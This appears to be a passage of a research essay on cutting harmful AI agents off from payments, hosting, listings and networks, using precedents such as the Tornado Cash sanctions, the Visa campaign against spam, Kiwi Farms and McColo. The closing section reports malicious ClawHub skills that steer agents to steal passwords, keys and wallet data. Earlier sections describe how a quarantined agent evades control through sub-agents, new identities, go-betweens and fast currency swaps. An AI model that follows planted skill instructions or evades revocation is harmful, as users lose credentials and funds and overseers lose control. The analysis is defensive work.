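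For the two months after this system began in September 2022, *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2023) attributes at least 46 percent of blocks to parties that excluded Tornado Cash transactions. With c at about a half, the formula implies an average delay of one extra slot. The median wait is easier to compare with the data. It should rise by 6 seconds when half of the blocks exclude these transactions, if they arrive evenly throughout a slot.

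Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, measured almost exactly that delay. Between 15 September and 30 November 2022, the median wait was 8.87 seconds for ordinary transactions and 14.93 seconds for sanctioned ones, a difference of 6.06 seconds. The match is this close partly by luck, because they did not control for other causes of delay, such as the fee the sender offered.

Wahrstätter and colleagues did compare transactions with similar fees, and found a larger gap. In November 2022, ordinary transactions waited 8.7 seconds on average, and Tornado Cash transactions waited 29.3 seconds. By the formula, the extra 20.6 seconds correspond to a compliance share of about 0.63. That is plausible, because 85 percent of blocks came through relays by then, and the company Flashbots had 79 percent of the relay market. About 67 percent of all blocks therefore came through Flashbots' relay, which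 forwarded no Tornado Cash transactions in the study's data. The estimate is rough, however, because individual waits varied widely.

Either way, the delay lasted only seconds. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) therefore describes such delays as friction from parties outside the protocol rather than exclusion by the protocol itself. Some senders also avoided the public queue by sending their transactions privately to whoever would include them, so they no longer relied on random selection. Wahrstätter and colleagues estimate that 16.8 percent of Tornado Cash transactions in a sample from early 2023 were sent privately, compared with about 3.5 percent of all transactions.

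The participants who promised to comply also made mistakes. Four relays claimed to follow the sanctions, but Yang and colleagues found that only Flashbots fully did so before 8 November 2022. On that day the Treasury added new addresses, and every relay then let some of them through. According to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023), Flashbots updated its list two days later. Yet on 29 November, according to Yang and colleagues, Flashbots let through a transaction involving one of the new addresses. The update may have been incomplete, or the relay may not have used that copy of the list. A further update, from 1 February 2023, was still missing from Flashbots' list on 1 May.

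Such errors matter mainly when nearly everybody complies, because if half of the network ignores the quarantine, the target will soon find a willing participant anyway. If everybody honoured a quarantine but missed the target once in every 500 attempts, c would be 0.998 at best, and the expected wait on Ethereum would be 100 minutes.

Heimbach and colleagues found that compliance fell over time. Relays that claimed to comply supplied more than 80 percent of relayed blocks at first, but only a little over 45 percent by the end of March 2023. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, followed the builders for longer and found a similar trend, with the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rising. But after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders began to comply, which left two builders responsible for over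 half of the blocks that still included Tornado Cash. If the builders of half the blocks still open to these transactions had also begun to comply, the expected wait for a transaction would have doubled, but it would still have gone through.

### Rules that override refusal

Ethereum's developers regard this kind of refusal as a weakness to fix, whoever the target is. Their concern has grown because block building is so concentrated. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) cites evidence that two builders assembled more than 80 percent of blocks in 2024 and 2025.

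The proposed remedy is an inclusion list, which names transactions that a block must contain. In a design called FOCIL, which as of July 2026 developers planned to deploy late in the year, a committee of validators draws up the list, and any one member can add a transaction. A builder that honours the quarantine must then include the listed transaction or give up the block. If the committee has ten members and 90 percent of validators honour the quarantine, the chance that all ten leave the target's transaction off is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the expected wait falls from 120 seconds to about 18.

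Abraham, Efron and Ren (2025) study protocols in which several parties share the task of choosing transactions. These protocols can guarantee that a transaction sent in time enters the next confirmed block whatever the leader does, but confirmation takes two extra rounds of messages.

Spiesberger and Hartenstein object that FOCIL is cheap to defeat, because nobody punishes a committee member who leaves a transaction out. They calculate that an adversary could bribe the whole committee for less than 2 euros per block, so excluding one transaction would cost at most 14,400 euros a day at 7,200 slots a day. Under their alternative, FairFIL, each builder must publish the transactions it has left out, a committee checks that record, and the next builder must include them or lose its entire reward for the block. A builder could still delay a transaction by one slot, but they estimate that a longer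 delay would cost about ten times as much as under existing proposals.

The calculation assumes that every participant takes any bribe that exceeds the lost fee, but Brownworth and colleagues found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks. The builders who included these transactions were apparently acting on principle, and people who already give up money to ignore a quarantine may not accept 2 euros to comply with it.

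Inclusion lists depend on a shared product, the block, which the other validators can reject if it breaks the rules. Most dealings between agents have no such shared product, so a protocol can't make the bakery buy flour from a seller it distrusts.

### How a revocation spreads

The compliance share c also changes over time, starting near zero when an issuer revokes an agent's credential and rising as services learn of the revocation. The issuer typically adds the credential to a status list, a published record of which credentials are still valid. Services download the list and keep a copy, because fetching it for every request would be slow and would reveal to the issuer whom they deal with. Until a service refreshes its copy, it will unknowingly accept the revoked agent, as the relays did with the new addresses.

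The delays add up. Suppose that an issuer takes 10 minutes to act on a report and republishes its list every hour. Services keep their copies of the list for up to 24 hours, and a service that accepts an agent gives it a pass valid for one hour. These figures are invented, but each step is common. In the worst case, the agent keeps its access for 26 hours and 10 minutes after somebody reports it. If the services' copies expire at evenly spread times, about half of the services will still accept the agent 12 hours after the new list appears.

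A service must also decide what to do when it cannot reach the list. If it accepts the agent anyway, as web browsers have usually done with website certificates, anyone who can take the list offline can suspend the quarantine. If it refuses, an ordinary outage at the issuer locks out every honest agent. Credentials that last only a few minutes avoid the need for a list, because the issuer can stop renewing the harmful agent's credentials. But honest agents then depend on the issuer's renewal service all day.

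A quarantine may also miss the harmful agent's sub-agents. An agent that delegates work often gives each sub-agent a credential that derives its authority from the agent's own. A service that checks the whole chain will reject the sub-agents as soon as it receives notice that the parent's credential has been revoked, so one revocation can cut off hundreds of them, but a service that checks only the last credential will keep accepting them. Revocation also doesn't affect accounts that sub-agents have opened in their own names, which responders have to find one by one. Where the revocation does reach sub-agents, it cuts off harmless ones in the middle of their tasks, perhaps after they have paid for something and before they have received it.

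### Returning under a new name

A quarantine also depends on participants recognizing the agent. Some stablecoin programs on Ethereum keep lists of blocked accounts. But a new account costs almost nothing, and Wahrstätter and colleagues question how effective such blocking is, because the owner can forward the assets to another account.

Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat. Reputations keep most people honest if names are permanent. If anyone can discard a bad name, participants can protect themselves by making newcomers "pay their dues", or accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, because a cheat who changes names has to start again as a newcomer. Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment, since nobody can tell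 them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other convention supports significantly more cooperation.

An agent network could impose dues by limiting new agents to small orders, or by paying them only after delivery. It could also charge an entry fee, which Friedman and Resnick also discuss. Suppose the flour seller makes 500 dollars under each name before buyers recognize it. A 5-dollar fee would not stop it. A 500-dollar fee would remove the profit, but it would also keep out an honest baker's agent that expects to earn 300 dollars. A deposit that the registry refunds after a year of good conduct would be fairer, though it would still favour operators with money to spare.

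Finally, Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person a single free pseudonym that cannot be replaced, and using encryption to hide who holds it. For agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because anyone can copy software.

Current identity schemes for agents mostly do not do this. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in 2025, lets anyone register an agent. Each registration creates a token that serves as the agent's identity, and clients can post feedback about the agent to a public record. An operator whose agent has a bad record can register it again for the price of a transaction, or buy an identity with a good record, because the tokens can be transferred. The standard leaves others to decide whose feedback to trust and how to treat an agent that has none, so the services that use the standard would have to impose any dues.

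*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, and argues that organizations should admit only registered agents. A banned operator would then need another legal person to be responsible for a new agent. This would make re-entry harder but not impossible, because setting up a company is cheap in many countries. The rule would also exclude operators who want to experiment anonymously.

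### Go-betweens

An agent that keeps its old name can still reach the compliant network through a go-between that deals with both. The flour seller might sell through a wholesaler with a clean record, without the bakery knowing. One go-between can make the refusals of everyone who trusts it ineffective, as long as it has enough capacity and charges less than the agent earns.

Participants can also refuse to deal with the go-between, which is known as a secondary boycott. Medieval Iceland used one when it threatened to outlaw anyone who sheltered an outlaw. On Ethereum, if 60 percent of validators leave Tornado Cash transactions out of their own blocks but accept blocks from others that include them, the expected wait for such a transaction is 30 seconds. In a secondary boycott, the same 60 percent would also refuse to vote for or build on any block that contains one. Only the majority's blocks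 would then count, and the target could be excluded for good. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no blockchain of this type can guarantee inclusion if more than half of its validators censor in this way. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign that anyone was trying to reject blocks on these grounds, although they did not study the question closely.

Agent networks seldom decide matters by majority, so a secondary boycott there would work by giving go-betweens a reason to stop serving the harmful agent. A payment service that earns 1 percent of its income from that agent would readily drop it if half of its other customers threatened to leave. The same threat would have little effect on a service that specializes in customers everyone else has refused.

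Secondary boycotts burden the people who carry them out. They have to find out whom their partners deal with, which the partners may reasonably regard as private, and they lose business with firms that did nothing wrong. If a harmful agent has 50 partners and each of those has 50 more, the boycott could affect up to 2,500 relationships. Some participants will abandon the quarantine rather than give up a valued partner, and c will fall. Secondary boycotts can also easily implicate innocent people. After the sanctions, some trading sites turned away users who had received funds from Tornado Cash, although the owner of an Ethereum address cannot decline an incoming payment.

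### Trade among the excluded

Agents that the compliant network has cut off can also trade with one another. This hardly matters when only one agent is in quarantine. If there are hundreds, one may rent out servers, another may run an open-weight model and a third may move money. Together they may replace many of the inputs that the compliant network withholds. BogusBazaar's core team and franchisees divided their work in a similar way.

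Excluded agents usually cannot supply one another with victims. A fraudulent shop still needs buyers from outside the group. But an agent attempting an intrusion may need no help beyond a server and a model from other excluded agents.

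## What happened when payment and trade were refused?

By 2010, people who sold counterfeit goods through spam could get nearly everything they needed from one another. They rented hijacked computers to send the emails, and when a company shut down one of their websites, they opened another. But their customers were ordinary people who wanted to pay by card, so the sellers still needed a bank.

### Following spam to the bank

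In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the supplier that the spam trade could least easily replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites with automated browsers. They concentrated on shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and traced them to 45 affiliate programs. These programs ran the shops and handled the orders, and paid independent spammers a commission of 30 to 50 percent for bringing in customers.

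To trace the money, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and 76 were authorized. The company that issued the cards could then tell them the acquiring bank, which is the bank that collects the payment for the seller. One order went to a shop called Pharmacy Express, whose web address somebody had registered with a Russian company nine days before the spam arrived. The shop ran on a machine in Brazil and its payment page on one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills came from India ten days later.

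Several of these suppliers looked like good places to intervene. One Russian registrar had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, and 100 network addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80 percent of the spam. Three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95 percent of the spam.

The banks were harder to replace than the spammers' other suppliers. A new domain could cost less than a dollar, and hijacked computers in Asia cost 5 to 10 dollars per thousand. A new merchant account (an account for taking card payments) required days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept a spammer as a customer. A supplier's share of the traffic is therefore a poor guide to what its refusal would achieve. Cutting off hosting would have required refusals from thousands of companies that had never served a spammer but could start at any time.

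When the researchers placed more orders four months later, many programs had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers should refuse certain payments to the banks on the list. A few test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. American issuers already blocked some online gambling payments this way.

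### Closing the accounts

The idea was soon tested. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules and raised its fines, and brand owners gained a quicker way to complain about counterfeits. A brand owner placed a test order and sent the evidence to the card network, which identified the acquiring bank. The bank then had to act or risk a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs over two years, with 429 successful orders, and obtained details of about 170 complaints.

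In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then compared what happened to their next purchase from the same program with what happened when an account had gone out of use without a complaint.

| Next purchase from the program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
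| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly made the sellers switch banks. Purchases stopped altogether barely more often after a complaint than without one, and for drugs they stopped less often, in 13 percent of cases compared with 18 percent. But switching was expensive. Banks that took high-risk customers commonly held back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than a million dollars.

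For software, by contrast, purchases stopped on 38 percent of the accounts that drew complaints, against 18 percent of those that did not. The 38 percent represents only 6 accounts out of 16, but the sellers' own statements support the finding. A large software manufacturer had complained about every program selling its products and then pursued each new account the programs opened, so any bank that accepted one of these programs could expect trouble almost at once. In late November 2011 a program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards a forum member wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", OEM being the trade's name for this kind of software. The drug sellers faced a less thorough campaign and had more money. One of their affiliates complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm",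 but many of the drug programs carried on.

The campaign was effectively a secondary boycott backed by fines. It worked as well as it did because all the acquiring banks depended on Visa, which made Visa a cut set by itself. A bank in Latvia or Azerbaijan could not do without Visa, so nobody had to convince it that counterfeit software was wrong.

### How the sellers adapted

Two programs that sold counterfeit software kept their bank accounts by removing the complaining manufacturer's products. They went on selling counterfeits of other companies' software, and their banks had no reason to act because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Some drug sellers similarly replaced brand names with generic ones, such as sildenafil citrate for Viagra.

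Other programs tried to stop investigators from buying anything, because investigators needed a payment to link a shop to its bank. Fourteen drug programs telephoned customers before accepting an order, and some asked for a photo ID or a prescription. These checks drove away real customers, and one affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were still going through. The checks also weaken the evidence a little, since some of the researchers' purchases may have failed because the seller suspected them, not because the shop had lost its bank.

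Sellers also disguised what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. When the study began, almost 90 percent of the drug payments had the right code. After Visa singled out the drug codes as high-risk, up to 70 percent had a wrong one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. One software program took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

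A few sellers gave up on cards and tried Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, but by all accounts the software sellers among them failed. McCoy and colleagues had earlier found that one large online pharmacy received over 95 percent of its revenue by card. Buyers could use Bitcoin to make a payment that Visa had refused, but few people buying cheap software in 2012 would have known how.

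Card networks did not put an end to fraudulent shops in general, and BogusBazaar was still taking card payments in 2024.

### Tornado Cash loses its crowd

Tornado Cash had no bank that could cut it off. After the United States sanctioned it in August 2022, its programs stayed on the blockchain and kept accepting deposits. But its main websites went offline, large wallet providers blocked access or displayed warnings, and some companies that relay transactions to the blockchain refused to relay Tornado Cash's. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* counts deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to 19 June 2025. On all three blockchains, activity fell by more than 90 percent within a month of the sanctions.

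The fall was damaging because the service needs many users to provide privacy. Everyone in a pool deposits the same sum, for example 1 ether (ETH, Ethereum's own currency), and withdraws it by proving that they know a secret recorded with one of the deposits, without revealing which. If 1,000 people have each made such a deposit, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money has just come out, but if only one person has, the observer knows. Every user who leaves therefore makes the service less private for the others and gives them a reason to leave too. The code could not replace these users, and their refusal hurt the service far more than the few seconds of delay that validators and relays caused.

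How far use fell is less certain. Brownworth and colleagues, who studied Ethereum up to December 2023, found a decline of 72 percent, as weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The 2025 study starts from a much higher figure of more than 3,800 deposits a week. At that rate, the roughly 202,000 Ethereum deposits it counts over more than five years would have taken only about a year. The higher figure probably describes a busy period, which would make the fall look steeper. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports a drop of about 83 percent in daily deposits by the beginning of October 2022, which is between the other two estimates.

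The studies also disagree about whether users came back. Brownworth and colleagues found that many withdrew at first, but the pools slowly refilled. Every pool except the one for 100 ETH deposits held more on average after the sanctions than before, so the service could still hide people, although fewer new addresses were joining. The 2025 study describes something more like a bank run, in which the Ethereum pools fell from more than 200,000 ETH to less than a third of that within 18 months and kept falling. But its own totals don't fit this well, since subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly a quarter below the earlier level. Brownworth and colleagues' account therefore seems more likely on this point.

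According to *zkMixer* (2025), a US appeals court held that the Treasury had no power to block code nobody can change, because such code is not the "property" of a foreign person. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. According to the 2025 study's abstract, activity then "partially recovered", but the study's own analysis finds no visible resurgence on any of the three blockchains. Its data end only three months after the sanctions were lifted.

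Some of the lost users had probably moved elsewhere, which the 2025 study could not observe. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, a rival called Railgun handled 13 percent of transactions through such services on Ethereum in 2022 and 71 percent in 2025. Railgun screens incoming deposits so that users can show their money is not tainted, which made it a safer option for people with innocent reasons for wanting privacy.

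The effect of sanctions also depended on where the users lived. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange, four months before Tornado Cash. Over the following months, Garantex's average monthly intake rose from 620.8 million dollars to 1.3 billion, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Most of the people who refused to use Garantex were not its customers. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes the increase to Garantex and most of its users being in Russia, where the government did not enforce the sanctions.

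### Who stayed

The sanctions were meant to stop criminals from using Tornado Cash, so a fall in total use does not show whether they worked. TRM Labs, another tracing company, found that ordinary users left faster than criminals. DL News' *Dirty crypto makes up growing share of assets in Tornado Cash* reports that by TRM's count the total volume fell by about 85 percent while the illicit share nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same period, the illicit volume fell to just under 30 percent of its former level (0.15 × 2 = 0.30), which is a large reduction in harm but smaller than the fall in total volume.

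Criminals were slower to leave because sanctions mainly threaten people who have something to lose, such as a job at an American company or an account with a law-abiding exchange. A thief with stolen money to hide is already avoiding the police, so he is close to being what Hathaway and Shapiro call a voluntary outcast. He does lose some privacy when other users leave, and TRM considers Tornado Cash less useful for laundering as a result.

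The reduction did not last, at least in dollars. According to Chainalysis figures in The Record, the money flowing into Tornado Cash more than doubled in 2024, to about 100 million dollars a month, and nearly a quarter of it, about 25 million dollars a month, was stolen. Batycka's *Over half a billion in crypto loot laundered via Tornado Cash* reports a higher estimate from a third tracing company, Global Ledger: over 552 million dollars in stolen funds between 1 January and 27 November 2024, or about twice the Chainalysis figure per month. Each company uses its own methods to decide which money is stolen, so neither figure is exact, but both show that thieves were using the service heavily while the sanctions were still in force.

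The analysis firm Bitrace estimated that roughly 2.5 billion dollars passed through Tornado Cash in 2025, according to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. That would be about double the Chainalysis figure for 2024. The estimate is weak evidence of a recovery, because it is second-hand and Bitrace may count money differently from Chainalysis.

These dollar amounts can be high even when there are few transactions, because a few large deposits carry most of the money. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) follows scammers who trick people into sending money to an address that resembles one they know. Between November 2022 and May 2025, these scammers put 38.09 million dollars into Tornado Cash in 422 deposits, which would hardly stand out in a count of transactions. The 173 deposits into the 100 ETH pool made up 92 percent of the value.

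### Who can refuse an agent's payment?

An agent can pay with a card its operator supplies, but the newer methods designed for agents mostly use stablecoins. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes x402, a system from the exchange Coinbase that lets software pay in stablecoins through an ordinary web request, for example to buy data or digital services. Gong expects agents to deal with one another on blockchains before they do through banks. A bank must identify its customer, screen for money laundering and settle who is liable before it opens an account, whereas any program can control a blockchain address. Strict checks at banks may therefore push agents towards payments that are harder to refuse.

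The parties who could refuse differ from one method to another.

| How the agent pays | Who can refuse or freeze the payment | How the agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Card from its operator | The bank that issued the card, the card network or the seller's bank | Another card or another method |
| Balance held by an exchange or payment company | That company | Withdrawing the money before the freeze |
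| Stablecoins from Circle or Tether, in the agent's own wallet | The issuer, which can freeze the tokens | Exchanging them for another currency before the freeze |
| DAI, a decentralized stablecoin, in its own wallet | No single issuer; a seller can decline it | Finding a seller who accepts it |
| ETH in its own wallet | Nobody can freeze it; a seller can decline it | Finding a seller who accepts it |

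The few large stablecoin issuers come closest to the position Visa held in the spam trade. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), from Chainalysis, says that Tether has frozen addresses linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion, which can make stablecoins a poor choice for criminals, but that stablecoins still made up 63 percent of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by volume. The risk of a freeze has evidently not driven criminals away. They may use stablecoins for the same reason as everyone else, because the coins are convenient and hold their value.

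One reason may be that an owner can move faster than an issuer. Before it can freeze an address, the issuer has to learn about it, judge the evidence sufficient and send an instruction to the blockchain. The owner can exchange the tokens in a single transaction, which normally takes seconds on Ethereum. In one case from the study of address poisoning, the thieves converted stolen Tether tokens into about 287 ETH, then sent it to Tornado Cash. Tether could have frozen the tokens before the exchange, but nobody could freeze the ETH afterwards. An agent that watched for signs of trouble could make the same exchange without waiting for a person to notice them.

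Faster warnings would help. TRM Labs' *Crypto crime* describes the Beacon Network, through which investigators can flag an address and alert exchanges immediately. The exchanges can then refuse to convert the money, so even someone holding ETH may have trouble turning it into dollars. TRM still recorded more money going to illicit addresses in 2025 than in any of the previous four years, though it attributes some of the increase to better detection.

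The effect of refusing payment also depends on whether the agent is trying to receive money or spend it. The spammers had to accept whatever their customers were willing to use, and most customers would not switch from cards to Bitcoin to buy a cheap copy of a program. The fraudulent flour seller would have the same problem with human bakers. If its customers are instead agents that already hold stablecoins, it can do without Visa, and only the stablecoin issuers could cut off most of its income. An agent that wants to spend money is harder to stop, because it needs just one seller who accepts what it has. This matters most when the agent is paying for the server it runs on.

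## What happened when messages, listings and hosting were refused?

An agent can do harm without taking or spending money, but it may still need others to carry its messages, list it where people look for software, or keep its server connected. For messages, the nearest precedent to a decentralized agent network is the Fediverse, a social network of several thousand servers with separate administrators and no owner. Users on different servers exchange posts through a shared protocol. An administrator can remove accounts only from her own server, but if another server tolerates harassment, she can defederate from it, which means blocking all traffic between the two servers.

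### Defederation

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 defederations from 2021 and 2022, involving 275 servers and 661 accounts that had previously been in contact with someone on the other side. The contact matters because many servers block others that their users have never dealt with, and those blocks have no visible effect on anyone's posting.

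People often drift away from social networks, so a fall in posting after a block does not prove that the block caused it. The researchers therefore paired each affected account with a control account that had not gone through a defederation but was similar in how much it posted, how many replies it sent, how many other servers it dealt with and how large its home server was. They discarded accounts without a close match, which left 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. They followed each account for 13 weeks before the block and 13 weeks after it.

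A difference-in-differences design compares the change in the affected accounts with the change in the controls:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (controls after − controls before)

The median account on a blocked server posted 18.5 times in the week before the block and 13 times in the week after. The median control posted 20.5 times in both weeks. Subtracting the controls' change from the blocked accounts' change gives an effect of 5.5 fewer posts. On the blocking servers, the median fell from 17 to 13, but the controls also fell, from 15 to 13, so the block can explain only 2 of the 4 lost posts. The method assumes that the accounts and their controls would have changed by the same amount without the block. Their trends before the block were similar enough to make this plausible.

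Two weeks are a noisy sample, so Colglazier and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the whole period. They estimated that the block reduced posting by blocked accounts by 21.4 percent, for example from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6. The study's coefficients imply a margin of error from about 11 to 31 percent. For accounts on blocking servers, the estimated fall was 8 percent, but the margin of error runs from a 22 percent fall to a 7 percent rise, so the effect may well be zero. A moderate loss is possible but unlikely, because over the whole period the median account on a blocking server wrote 54.5 fewer posts after the block than before it, and the median control wrote 53.5 fewer.

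The researchers also scored each post with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful. They found no measurable change in toxicity on either side.

The blocks protected users on the blocking servers by stopping posts from the blocked servers, and these users' own activity fell little, if at all. But the blocks did not improve the behavior of users on the blocked servers. There was little reason to expect improvement, because nobody on a blocked server is automatically told why it was blocked. On Mastodon, the most popular Fediverse software, users on the blocked server just lose their followers on the blocking server.

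Some of the people who posted less may have opened accounts elsewhere or turned to private messages, and the study could not observe either. Posting probably also fell because people lost interest when they lost readers. An agent can keep posting at the same rate without readers, so its operator would have to lose interest for the same effect.

### Kiwi Farms

When one server blocks another, the blocked server stays connected to the rest of the Fediverse. In 2022, infrastructure companies tried to remove a harassment forum, Kiwi Farms, from the internet. A member had falsely reported a Canadian trans activist for murder, which sent armed police to her home. She then campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, tracked the effects using a copy of the forum's 10.1 million posts and estimates of its web traffic.

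The companies that protected the forum from flooding attacks were the first to refuse it service. A controversial site can hardly stay online without such protection, because its opponents will attack it.

| Date in 2022 | Who refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare, which had protected the forum for years | Activity fell by about 20 percent, and the forum continued at a Russian address |
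| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor | The Russian address went down, and visitors tried others |
| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection service, and the provider of one of the forum's domains | Every address was down by 18 September, and the forum returned on 27 September |
| 23 October | Zayo, one of about 15 carriers at the top level of the internet | The forum was down for a week and returned on 30 October |

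By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all settled at about half their earlier level. About 87 percent of casual users had left, but half of the core members, who had written most of the posts, stayed. The publicity also attracted people. After Cloudflare's announcement, searches for the forum rose sevenfold and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined, whose posts were at least twice as toxic as usual for two weeks. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so it isn't clear how much the victims benefited.

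The forum came back because its operators had a complete copy of it and could replace each supplier that refused to serve it. When the third protection service withdrew, they built their own defence from free software. They moved to a new hosting company, and later to one that the forum's owner had founded, and sent their traffic through carriers that would still take it. Members talked on Telegram while the forum was down and returned when it came back.

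The campaigners, by contrast, thought they had won. "Kiwi Farms is dead, and I am moving on to the next campaign", the activist wrote. The campaigners' tweets fell from nearly 900 on their busiest day in August to almost none by late September.

Earlier refusals had achieved even less. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped the forum in 2016 without any visible effect on its activity. A forum, unlike the sellers of counterfeit software, can run without payments from its members as long as somebody covers the bills. In 2021 the company that registered the forum's domain also dropped it, but gave it 14 days to find another registrar, and the switch caused no disruption.

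Harica, a Greek organization, had more power than the other suppliers but hesitated to use it. It was one of only two organizations that issued security certificates for dark web addresses, and Kiwi Farms had such an address. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates. Its support staff received threats, but also a polite message about how few alternatives the forum had. Harica postponed the decision the next day to wait for a police investigation. A supplier that is hard to replace has good reason to be cautious, because it can do the most harm by refusing the wrong target.

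The companies took Kiwi Farms offline for about 15 days in September and October. In 2017 its owner switched it off himself for 19 days after people harassed his family. Vu and colleagues conclude that action against individual suppliers is unlikely to be very effective unless somebody can arrest, legally restrain or deter the people who maintain the site.

### Communities that moved after a ban

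Reddit has an owner who can remove a community from the site completely, but the members can still meet elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) studied two communities that moved to their own websites with their leaders' help: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum associated with several mass murderers.

In Colglazier and colleagues' summary of the results, activity declined after both moves, but one community became more toxic and more radical. Vu and colleagues identify that community as r/The_Donald. They also say that two new incel websites grew rapidly, which could still fit with an overall decline if the sites started from nothing and stayed smaller than the old forum.

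Members of r/The_Donald had plenty of warning. They were discussing a move in 2017, and when Reddit restricted the forum in 2019, its moderators built a backup site and advertised it at the top of the forum's page.

### McColo

The sudden disconnection of a hosting company in 2008 had a larger effect. McColo, in California, housed the servers that controlled six major botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Researchers believed these computers sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008). The journalist Brian Krebs contacted the two main carriers that connected McColo to the internet, and the company went offline on 11 November.

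Boulton (2009), in *Google*, reports that spam fell by 70 percent overnight. Spamhaus, an organization that compiles blocklists of known spam sources, saw a fall of about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus suggests that the lowest figures came from places that counted only the spam that got past its blocklists.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) describes a sharp fall in spam at a British internet provider. Spam from blacklisted addresses fell more than spam overall, but filters were already stopping much of the blacklisted spam, so users probably noticed less improvement than the raw counts suggest.

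Spam began to rise again after two weeks. Boulton reported that Google's count in late January was 156 percent higher than in November. If that is measured from the low point, spam had returned to about 77 percent of its old level (0.30 × 2.56 = 0.77). Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), also using Google's figures, dates the full recovery to the second half of March. Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009) reports that the German email company eleven dated it to the first week of February. The relief therefore lasted three to four months.

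During the outage McColo regained a connection for a few hours through the carrier Telia, and Spamhaus saw the hijacked computers sending spam again. Nobody had cleaned them. Their malicious software was still there, ready for orders, and the carriers had only cut off the controllers. This was a quarantine that ended most of the harm for a time without halting the machines that did it. (In some later cases police removed the malware remotely, which is closer to a halt.)

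A similar cut could separate an agent from sub-agents on other machines, but it would be less reliable. The hijacked computers of 2008 needed somebody to tell them what to send, whereas a sub-agent with access to its own model might keep following its last instructions.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The closest case involving AI agents comes from 2026. Users of OpenClaw, the agent software behind MJ Rathbun, can extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code. The main source is a public registry called ClawHub. A malicious skill can turn a harmless agent into a harmful one, because the agent follows the skill's instructions using its own access to files, passwords and accounts.

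Researchers exposed a large campaign at the start of February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February they had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. To publish one, an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old, and ClawHub did not check who owned the account. A deleted skill was therefore easy to replace. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a skill called "clawhub" disappeared from the registry on 3 February, but a variant called "clawdhub1" soon had nearly 100 installations.

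Delisting worked better over a longer period. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills that were on ClawHub on 20 April and confirmed that 627 were malicious. On 15 July only 23 of them could still be found, all labeled "malicious" or "suspicious". The count does not include malicious skills published after April.

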